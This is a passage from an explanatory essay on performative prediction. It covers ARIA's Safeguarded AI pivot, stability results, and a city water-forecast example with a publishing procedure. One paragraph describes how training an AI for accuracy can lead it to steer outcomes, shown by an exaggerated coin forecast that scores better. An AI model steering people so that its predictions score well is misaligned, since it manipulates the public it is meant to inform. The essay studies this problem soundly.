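Ammann's program has not yet tested a guarantee of this kind. The British research agency ARIA launched it to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as energy grids and supply chains. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's first director, David Dalrymple, explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the same abilities anyway.

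According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second phase of applications in physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects instead. The first-phase projects will run to completion. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgent need for better cyber defense, and doesn't mention the difficulty of modeling people.

The May 2026 plan still lists water systems among possible later uses. Ammann suggests that for scientific models, including models of whole economies, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A model of water demand could be fully consistent and still wrong about how residents respond to fear.

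### Forecasts that stay true after publication

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When developers retrain a model on data shaped by its own predictions, the predictions change, and so does the behavior that follows. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a loop between fitting a model and a shift in the data.

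Suppose the city now publishes a forecast of demand. Demand will rise by 6 percent if it publishes nothing, and by an extra half a point for each point in the published forecast, because residents who expect heavy use fill their tanks early. If the city publishes 6 percent, demand rises by 9. If it publishes 9 the next year, demand rises by 10.5, and then by 11.25. The forecasts approach 12 percent, which stays true after publication because:

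$$6 + 0.5 \times 12 = 12$$

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data its predictions produce. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model when behavior does not respond too strongly to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. But if each point in the city's published forecast raised demand by 1.2 points, the forecasts would climb without limit. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of continuously learning methods also reaches stable models.

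Long before machine learning, economists asked whether a public forecast could stay accurate after people reacted to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, since people could react in ways that made them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts could influence events and still be right. Perdomo shows that a computer can find such forecasts efficiently. He also describes the problem as central to the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behavior when policy changes, so models based on the old policy mislead.

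Perdomo warns that a forecast that stays true can still be undesirable. In the water example, the stable forecast is a 12 percent rise in demand, but the reserves can cover only 10 percent. The city's only accurate forecast would therefore cause a shortage that publishing no forecast would have avoided. If the city published 6 percent instead, demand would rise by 9 percent and the reserves would suffice, but the forecast would be false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning about people from steering them. A city that understated demand to calm people would be steering them, and residents could find out by comparing the forecast with meter readings.

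Training an AI for accuracy can lead it to steer outcomes even if nobody intended that. The 2020 paper uses a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. If the chance is 70 percent when the forecast is 50 percent, and rises by a tenth of a point for each point added to the forecast, then a forecast of 72.2 percent matches the chance it produces. But a forecast of 75 percent has the smallest average squared error, even though it raises the chance to only 72.5 percent. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes the tosses slightly more predictable.

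These results are hard to apply to rare announcements. Perdomo's method learns from many observations of how people respond, and halving its error takes roughly four times as many observations. A city that makes one announcement a year would wait decades for enough data. The 2020 theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, but residents who lived through a false alarm last spring may respond differently this year.

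### A procedure for the operator

An operator can't prove how the public will read an announcement, but it can prepare for different readings and check which occur. Evidence from central banking supports only some of the steps below.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Label forecasts and commitments separately | Evidence from central banking, with mixed results |
| Publish commitments before the forecasts they might reveal | Proposal |
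| Test drafts on samples of the public | Proposal, with a similar experiment in central banking |
| Measure responses after release | Evidence from central banking |

The city could put its commitment and its weather forecast in separate documents. The commitment would state its dates, the conditions that would release the city from it, and who can change it. The forecast would state that the city may revise it at any time. Investors have treated the Riksbank's labeled forecasts as forecasts, but many Australians took their central bank's "2024" as a promise, although the bank had only said what it expected. Labeling a forecast is therefore not enough if people remember only the number in it. Anthropic now distinguishes its commitments from public goals on which it will grade itself. The city could use that wording as a model, but it provides no evidence of how people interpret the distinction.

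The commitment should come out in October, before anyone can forecast the spring, and the forecast in February. The city should publish the proof or the code with the commitment, because a proof released in the middle of a dry winter could alarm people too. The argument for this order is based on the probabilities in the drought example, and none of the central bank studies tested it.

Before publishing, the city could show different drafts to random groups of residents and ask each person how likely the pumps are to run until June and how likely a drought is. If answers typically vary by 25 points around the average, the average from a group of 200 is accurate to about 3.5 points. Allowing for that error, a draft that leaves residents' average estimate of the chance of drought at 48 percent would fall just within the limit of 53, while one that leaves it at 52 would be too risky. Coibion,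 Gorodnichenko and colleagues used random groups like this to study the Fed's new strategy, but around the time of its announcement, not to choose the wording. A test in October may understate the alarm the same words would cause in a dry February.

After the release, the city should put the same two questions to the same people within a day or two. If it waited a month, a dry spell could also change their answers, just as other economic news complicates the monthly surveys of forecasters. The city can also read its water meters every hour and bring in extra supply if demand has risen by, say, 7 percent. The readings would also help it correct its model. If demand turned out to rise by 0.5 percent instead of 0.3 for each percentage point of believed chance of drought, the reserves would suffice only while that believed chance stayed below 40 percent, and the engineers would have to redo their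 proof.
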